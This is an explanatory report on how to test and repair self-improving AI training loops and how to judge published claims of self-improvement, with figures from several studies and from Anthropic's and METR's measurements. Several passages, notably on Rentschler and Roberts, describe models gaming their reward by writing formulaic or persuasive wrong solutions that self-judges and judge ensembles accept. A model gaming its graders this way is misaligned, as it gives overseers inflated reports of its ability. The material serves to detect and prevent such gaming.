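A fuller test of a scorer checks that known right answers pass and that known wrong and empty ones fail. Comparing the current system with itself should give a tie, and comparing it with a deliberately damaged copy should lead to the copy being rejected. The swapped arguments would have failed that last check immediately. A few dozen items are enough to expose such a bug, so the loop can run the test every round. If the scorer has a bug, every promotion since the bug appeared is unreliable, and the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before it.

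### Separating a better model from a changed criterion

If the scorer works as written, the next step is to have an outside grader mark a random sample of what the filter accepted. Suppose the pass rate is 85%, and the grader finds that 134 of 200 accepted outputs are right, or 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 74%. A sample of rejected outputs makes the result more useful. If 20 of 100 rejected outputs are right, then

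accuracy = 0.85 × 0.67 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.60

β = (0.85 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.70

Repeating this on saved outputs from the first round shows whether the blind spot has grown.

When the filter has changed during the run, the developer should have several saved checkpoints answer the same problems and score their outputs with both the old and the new filter. These invented figures show how to read the result:

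| | Old filter's pass rate | New filter's pass rate | Right, by outside grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-one model | 65% | 78% | 60% |
| Round-ten model | 74% | 85% | 60% |

The loop's reported score rose from 65% to 85%. Changing the model with the filter held fixed accounts for 7 to 9 of those 20 points, and changing the filter with the model held fixed accounts for 11 to 13. The outside grader found no improvement, so even the 7 to 9 points came from outputs that pass both filters more often without being right more often. The two rows would be the same if only the filter had changed, and the last column would also have risen if the model had improved.

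If the outside grader agrees with the filter but the gains from promoted changes disappear on new tasks, the loop has been promoting changes that scored well by chance. It needs a larger gate set or a stricter promotion rule, not a new filter.

In other cases, most accepted outputs are right but the held-out score still falls, which points to the training itself. A short run from the same checkpoint can test this by using an answer key instead of the filter. When *More Convincing, Not More Correct* made that swap, the gain was so small that a better filter could not have helped much.

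### Early stopping and known answers

Most evidence on repairs comes from loops that had a safeguard from the start, not from loops that failed and recovered. Pu and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found little evidence of systems improving again after a repair.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, compared several safeguards in one setting. Qwen3-4B-Base solved GSM8K problems and judged its own solutions by answering "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on true answers. When training continued well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with some repeating the final answer many times and others simply asserting that no other conclusion was logical.

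Early stopping on a small labelled set avoids the collapse by keeping a version from before the drop. In the majority-voting run on DAPO, it would have preserved a doubling of accuracy. But Rentschler and Roberts point out that early stopping leaves the judge's weakness in place, so the loop can't safely continue. The labelled set also has to be large enough to detect the drop. With 200 tasks and 15% disagreement between versions, the standard error of a change is about 2.7 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline of 3 points.

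Adding judges did not solve the problem. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from four models, three of them frozen and from other families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the generator learned to write wrong solutions that most of the judges endorsed.

Putting the right answer in the judge's prompt for a fixed share of the training problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and slipped slightly when it was 1%.

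Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it makes the penalty for a confident "No" large. Some invented probabilities show how a small share of labels could matter so much. Suppose that without the key, a plain right answer gets a "Yes" probability of 0.90 and a persuasive wrong one gets 0.99. The wrong answer's reward is then about 0.1 higher. With the key, suppose the right answer gets 0.99 and the wrong one 0.001, so the wrong answer's reward is 6.9 lower. If 10% of problems have keys, then averaged over all problems, persuasion loses 0.69 where there is a key and gains 0.09 where there isn't. At 1%, it loses 0.07 and gains 0.09, so the two nearly balance.

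One percent of 10,000 problems is only 100 labels, which most developers could collect. But the result comes from one model on school mathematics, where answers are short and the model soon solved nearly all the problems. Cheating may be harder to prevent on tasks the model mostly fails. The labelled problems become training data, so they can't be part of the held-out set.

### A slower teacher and stricter checks

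In ordinary majority voting, the model that earns the reward also casts the votes, so a bad habit immediately changes which answers count as right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, gave the votes to a *teacher*, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each step, they updated the teacher's weights as

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

and raised α from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the course of training. At 0.9999, a sudden change in the model's weights has only about 1% of its full effect on the teacher after 100 steps.

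When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems, training collapsed if the rewards came from a vote among the current model's own answers, but not if they came from a vote among the slow teacher's answers. Another method used the winning answer to a paraphrase of each problem to reward solutions to the original, and the reverse. Training with this method stayed stable on MATH problems but collapsed on DAPO.

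| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Current model's vote | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Vote on a paraphrase | 78.4 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Teacher that never changes | 78.0 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

On AIME, a teacher that never changed had nearly all of the slow teacher's advantage over the current model's vote. Keeping the votes separate from the current model may therefore matter more than updating the teacher. True answers still did far better on all three tests.

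On GSM8K, training with the slow teacher scored 94.0%, compared with 87.2% for training with true answers. But the untrained model scored only 27.8% on GSM8K and 72.4% on the harder MATH-500, so much of its initial shortfall on GSM8K must have come from something other than ability, such as the format of its answers.

A slowly updated teacher delays the feedback but adds no new information. If the starting model usually gives the same wrong answer to a problem, that answer will still win the vote, and if the model drifts gradually, the teacher can eventually drift with it.

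Checking the reasoning steps adds information. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* reports that its method, VSI, which checks the steps, left accuracy on MATH-500 five points higher than checking the answer alone. That is about the smallest difference that 500 problems can reliably detect. The loop also had an answer key, so the result doesn't show that step checks can replace one. A model can also learn to write unsound steps that pass the checks.

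### VeriFine's repair cycle

VeriFine combines detection, human labels, a revised judge and a restart. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model that views a driving scene, explains what to do and plans a path. A judge scores each output on criteria such as whether the action is safe and whether the explanation matches what the cameras show, and that score is the reward for reinforcement learning.

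Every 150 training steps, the fixed anchor judge scores the model on 2,134 monitoring scenes by comparing its reasoning with explanations that people have checked. If P is that score and R is the score from the judge that supplies the reward, the system calculates

- stagnation, the average of the last four changes in P
- discrepancy, |change in R − change in P|

and uses a threshold of 0.5. Suppose P has gone from 67.0 to 67.3, 67.2, 67.5 and 67.4. The average change is 0.1. If R rose by 1.8 at the last check while P fell by 0.1, the discrepancy is 1.9. Performance has stalled and the reward no longer follows it, so the system asks people for help.

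The average of four changes is the total change divided by four, so noise affects it little. The discrepancy depends on a single step, so it is less reliable. If a scene's score typically moves by 20 points between checks, chance alone shifts P by about 0.4, close to the threshold.

The system then collects outputs from the newest model, especially ones that the judge scored inconsistently or with little certainty. High-scoring outputs are also worth including because the judge's worst mistakes may be among them. Experts score the outputs, and an agent rewrites the judge's scoring guide. The agent keeps a revision only if the judge agrees better with the experts on the new cases without getting much worse on the old ones. Where disagreements remain, the experts see the judge's reasons and can correct the judge, clarify the guide or change their own scores.

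The revised judge is too slow to score every training output, so a small model learns to imitate it. The system then selects 25,000 training scenes, and training restarts from the original model with the same budget. Restarting discards earlier training, but it prevents each version from inheriting habits that a previous judge rewarded and allows a fair comparison of how much each judge helps.

The repair needed only 612 expert-scored cases across all rounds. The first small judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the experts' on the first round's mostly ordinary scenes. On difficult scenes answered by the improved model, the correlation was only 0.07, so a judge can evidently do well on old outputs and be almost useless on new ones. Revision raised the correlation on the difficult scenes to 0.74.

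The table gives the anchor judge's scores on 2,772 separate test scenes, where the original model scored 60.6:

| Judge that supplied the reward | Trained on random scenes | Trained on scenes chosen with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The rows with random scenes differ mainly in the judge, and revising the judge raised the score by nearly 10 points. Training on random scenes with the first judge left the model worse than before.

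These scores may overstate how much the repair helped. The anchor judge learned from ratings by Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and the main judge is built on Claude, so the two probably share some bias (λ > 0 in the earlier notation). A measure that involves no judge improved much less. The average distance between the model's planned path and the one a human driver took rose from 2.139 to 2.177 metres in the first round, then fell to 2.117 by the end of the third. That measure is imperfect too, since a scene often has more than one good path.

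### Admitting a new judge

A loop that replaces its evaluator needs a rule for when a new one may take over. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into periods and keeps one evaluator fixed during each. Between periods, the current evaluator competes with its challengers on the fixed labels mentioned earlier. The one with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy wins, and the current evaluator stays if there is a tie.

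The cautious estimate is a low percentile of the range of accuracies consistent with the results. Suppose the current evaluator is right on 160 of 200 cases and a challenger is right on 41 of 50. The challenger has the higher raw accuracy, 82% against 80%. But its 5th-percentile estimate is about 71%, against about 75% for the current evaluator, so the current evaluator stays.

After replacing the evaluator, the system deletes every score the old one influenced. It rescores old candidates from their saved outputs, but only when the search needs them. This keeps the search from comparing scores given under different criteria.

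Iacob and colleagues show that a new evaluator can be at most 6 points less accurate than the one it replaces if, for example, every accuracy estimate is within 3 points of the truth. This guarantee covers only the kinds of cases in the labelled set, and VeriFine's first judge shows that accuracy on those cases may be a poor guide to accuracy on new outputs. The Red Queen Gödel Machine can therefore also reward challengers for rejecting outputs that the displaced evaluator accepted. That could make evaluators too strict if some of those outputs were good, so performance on the labelled cases still counts.

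On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, a search with an evolving code reviewer produced an agent that passed 82.1% of held-out tasks. The agent from a search with fixed evaluation passed 75.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the admission rule, and the reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 112 tasks, which would make the lead eight tasks.

### When repairs use up the held-out set

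A gate set becomes a development set once someone uses its failures to design a repair. VeriFine's monitoring scenes are a development set because they trigger repairs and guide the choice of training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore report results on separate test scenes.

Choosing the best of several repairs by their gate scores has a milder effect, like choosing the best checkpoint. With ten equally good repairs, 500 gate tasks and 15% disagreement, the winner will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Differences between runs can inflate the score much more. MedForge-RSI's highest final score among 47 completed configurations was 87.0%, but when Chen and Feng repeated that run with new training images, the repeats scored 76.5% and 74.5%. Repeating the winning repair is often more useful than trying an eleventh.

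Chen and Feng state that their test sets influenced no decisions, but they also describe an automatic rollback that responded to the test score. That would make the main test set a gate set in the configurations with rollback. Their final evaluation is better evidence because it used separate images. On its 2,000 undistorted images, one configuration raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.9%.

The developer should replace the gate set before restarting the loop if anyone has read its tasks or used its scores to choose a repair. The developer can then use the old tasks to check that the same fault doesn't return. If the developer received only an alarm and diagnosed the fault from practice outputs, the gate set can stay in use, but the alarm counts against its budget.

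Pu and colleagues recommend judging changes to an improvement procedure with *paired continuations*, which start the old and new procedures from the same system and give them equal budgets. A developer can run the faulty and repaired loops this way, then compare the two resulting models on gate tasks not used in the diagnosis or the repair.

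## Judging a reported self-improvement

Readers of a paper or company blog post about a finished loop usually have a few headline scores and perhaps some code, but not the saved checkpoints and rejected outputs that the developer could examine. They can still work out exactly what the writers claim, and whether the experiment could have come out differently if the claim were false.

### Five claims

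"The system improved itself" can mean several things. Chen and colleagues separate one claim about the final system from four about the process that produced it. Two of the four concern the *improver*, the part of a system that proposes changes. In an agent loop, the improver might be the prompt and code that the agent uses to look for edits, and some loops let the agent rewrite these too.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common substitute |
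|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Starting and final systems tested on sealed tasks, with an independent grader and equal budgets | A higher internal score, or a count of promotions |
| Gains add up over rounds | Held-out scores at rounds chosen in advance, on the same tasks | Internal scores for each round, or one held-out test at the end |
| The loop works when rerun | Two or more complete runs from the same start, each with a held-out test | One final system, tested several times |
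| The improver got better | Earlier and later improvers applied to the same system with the same budget | A better final system, or an improver that can edit itself |
| Those gains compound | Repeated comparisons of that kind, with a growing advantage and the total cost | Internal scores that rise faster and faster |

A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three claims, and many useful loops do. A later improver can also be better than an earlier one even when the system's own scores have levelled off. Writers who claim only that the system got better therefore need only the evidence in the first row.

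Unless a rule such as REUSE limits false promotions, the number of promotions is weak evidence of a better system, because luck alone promotes about four of 99 equally good proposals. A large gain on the tasks that guided the loop can also shrink on other tasks. Chen and colleagues cite the Mendel Gödel Machine, a loop that evolves coding agents. Its accuracy on the 60 tasks that guided the evolution rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, but the finished agent gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. The gains needn't match, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, but only the held-out gains support a claim about programming in general.

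Crediting the loop itself for the gain also requires showing that a simpler method with the same resources wouldn't have produced it. For example, a loop that tries 200 successive edits could be compared with the original agent making 200 independent attempts and keeping the best. If the loop's attempts use more tokens or longer training, the comparison needs to match those too.

ECG-RSI, a loop that revises its own data pipeline, reduced the error rate on its feedback set from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the gains in successive rounds were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and scores on three of the benchmarks fell in the last round. About four-fifths of the total gain came in the first round. A single test at the end would have shown only the total of about 16 points, which might have suggested that each round adds about five.

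Measuring how reliably a self-improvement loop works requires running the whole loop several times, because testing one final model with five random seeds measures only the noise in the test. Even two successful runs are modest evidence, since a loop that is equally likely to help or to harm would succeed in both a quarter of the time. It would succeed in all of five runs about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues ask writers to state what they are estimating, such as the average gain or the chance of any gain.

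### Why one run cannot show a better improver

Two systems with the same score can differ greatly in how easy they are to improve. Suppose two programs fail every test, one because its whole approach is wrong and the other because it is missing a single line. Any competent improver will raise the second program's score far more than the first's.

Chen and colleagues reduce this to two states, A and B. Both score zero, and every improver gains 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B:

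| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (observed) |

If a run applies the earlier improver to A and the later one to B, it produces only those two results. The later improver appears to gain 0.7 more, although the two improvers are equally good. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a system's gains shrink as it approaches a perfect score, even if its improver is getting better.

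Recording more rounds doesn't help if each state of the system always comes with the same improver. Chen and colleagues prove that the data are then equally consistent with an improver that makes no difference. Real loops may be a little more informative, since chance can give the same system different improvers in different runs.

A *swap test* supplies the missing observations. The researcher makes two copies of one starting system and has the earlier improver work on one and the later improver on the other, with the same budget for each. The researcher then scores the two resulting systems on sealed tasks. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, which have the same design.

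In MetaRSI, one of the systems in the census, the original improver added 4.9 points to a released system's score, and the updated improver added 7.2. The budgets were equal and the test data was sealed, so the 2.3-point difference is evidence of a better improver, at least for that starting system. Whether an improver helps can also depend on the model it runs on. STOP, a system that rewrites its own improver, produced an improver that helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

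A swap test can also be inconclusive. The AIDE² paper compares an improver that the system discovered with one that people engineered, using three runs of each. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, three runs of each improver can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.05 or more, so the test could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

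A comparison of improvers has to keep everything else identical. SwarmRSI gave one side of its comparison research notes from earlier tasks, but those notes contained parts of solutions, so they could have raised that side's score even if its method of improvement was no better.

Many researchers run the loop once with a changing improver and once with a fixed one. This is a reasonable test of whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. But after the first round, the two improvers are usually working on different systems, so the comparison can't establish that the later improver would do better than the fixed one if both started from the same system.

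To show compounding, researchers have to repeat the swap test with successive improvers. If each new improver beats the previous one by 2 points when both start from the same systems, the improvers are getting better at a steady rate. Advantages of 1, 2 and then 4 points would suggest compounding over those rounds, if the differences exceed the noise. The total resources used also matter, because a developer may have achieved each larger advantage by running a much larger search.

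### How often studies report this evidence

Chen and colleagues searched arXiv for titles and abstracts that mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. Of 173 records, 114 reported a loop that somebody had run and evaluated, and 90 of those described it as recursive self-improvement.

| Evidence | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Tests on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
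| Held-out scores across rounds, among studies claiming that gains add up | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Two or more complete runs with held-out tests | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A comparison method with the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| A swap test with equal budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The last row is easy to miss when reading the papers, because 23 of the 26 report some comparison involving the improver, and 22 of those 23 favor the new method. But only four of the comparisons are complete swap tests. The later improver won three of these, and the fourth, STOP's, had mixed results. Of the other 19, seven compared a changing improver with a fixed one, three started both improvers from the same system without stating equal budgets, and nine made some other comparison, such as freezing the judge.

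The 60% figure is probably too high. A language model proposed the codes for every study in the first pass, and people individually checked only a random sample and the improver comparisons. In the sample, an independent human coder disagreed with the first pass in 177 places. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from which source, sided with the human in 174 of them.

The model overcounted some kinds of evidence and undercounted others. It found tests on tasks unused for selection in 66% of the sampled studies, compared with a final figure of 41%. It found held-out scores across rounds in only 24%, compared with a final figure of 45%. Among the 22 sampled studies that call their own loop recursive self-improvement, human-checked figures show that 45% tested on tasks unused for selection and 14% had two or more audited reruns.

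Those percentages are based on counts of only ten and three studies. The 95% intervals are roughly 27% to 65% and 5% to 33%, so the percentages are consistent with the census figures of 60% and 22%. Chen and colleagues also revised their coding rules after seeing the disagreements and recoded the other studies, which may have removed some of the errors, but nobody has checked the revised rules on a fresh sample.

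The census counts what papers report, so it records unreported experiments as absent. It also covers only work that uses the phrase. A separate set of 20 established works showed a similar pattern, with 95% testing the final system at least partly on held-out tasks but only 25% auditing reruns. In most cases the published evidence can't show whether the loop failed, and 64 of the 90 studies gave no paired scores that could have revealed a divergence.

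### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Companies that train the largest models make related claims about their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform.

The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. No measured area had reached AL5.

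According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much of each kind of work AI was doing, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

None of this addresses any of the five claims. The index measures who does the work, so even if every rating is right, it doesn't show that Claude's work is as good as the work it replaced or that the next model will be better. The index has no held-out score because it doesn't test performance. The rater's independence from the system it rates still matters, and here both are Claude models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated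 work and the lack of standard methods.

A small leniency could change the headline figure considerably, because most of the work is just below the AL4 line. Suppose that exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and that the rater wrongly moves one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4 and makes no opposite mistakes. If x is the true share at AL4, then

x + 0.1 × (90 − x) = 26

which gives a true share of about 19%. Leniency is less likely to account for the whole rise since February. To produce 26% from nothing, the rater would have had to promote 29% of AL3 work wrongly in August while making almost no such mistakes in February.

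In a stronger check, people would rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing Claude's ratings. They would need to use the same categories and weights for both months, because otherwise a change in the mix of work could look like automation. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk teams have, and to have them monitor measurements like these.

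### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator had already begun work on the harder question of whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up and how much of the change was due to AI. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's staff survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

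Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and its researchers' best guess was that much of the speedup came from AI itself.

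This resembles a claim that an improver got better, where the improver is the whole company, including its staff, models and tools. But the evidence has the same problem as the two-state example, because the company worked on 2025 models in 2025 and 2026 models in 2026. Ruling out training compute removes one alternative explanation, but better data or a larger staff could also have contributed, and recent models may have reached a stage where benchmark scores rise more easily. METR itself cautioned that the speedup might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

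A small version of the swap test could narrow this down. Comparable research teams could start from the same model with the same time and computing budget. Some would use the current version of Claude and others the version from a year ago. Outside graders would compare the models the teams produced. This would measure Claude's contribution to that project, but not to the company's research as a whole.

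The public can check little of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it model access and computing credits.

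Outside access was still useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers who must rely on an outside evaluator's judgment should at least know what the evaluator saw, who could edit the published version and whether the redacted material affected the conclusions.

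### A checklist

If a report leaves one of these questions unanswered, the corresponding part of the developers' claim is unsupported, even though they may have run the experiment.

1. Which of the five claims do the writers make, and for what kinds of tasks?
2. Did any test task influence a choice, including when to stop and which round's model to report?
3. Who or what graded the final test, and how well did that grader agree with experts or executable checks on outputs from the last round?
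4. Did the starting and final systems have equal budgets, and could a simple search with the loop's total budget have done as well?
5. How many complete runs did the developers start, and what happened in every one of them?
6. If they claim that gains add up, what were the held-out scores between the first round and the last?
7. If they claim a better improver, did the earlier and later improvers start from identical systems with the same budget?
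8. Did people repair the system, or did anyone change the filter or the tests, during the run?
9. What evidence did the developers withhold, and has anyone independent of them seen it?
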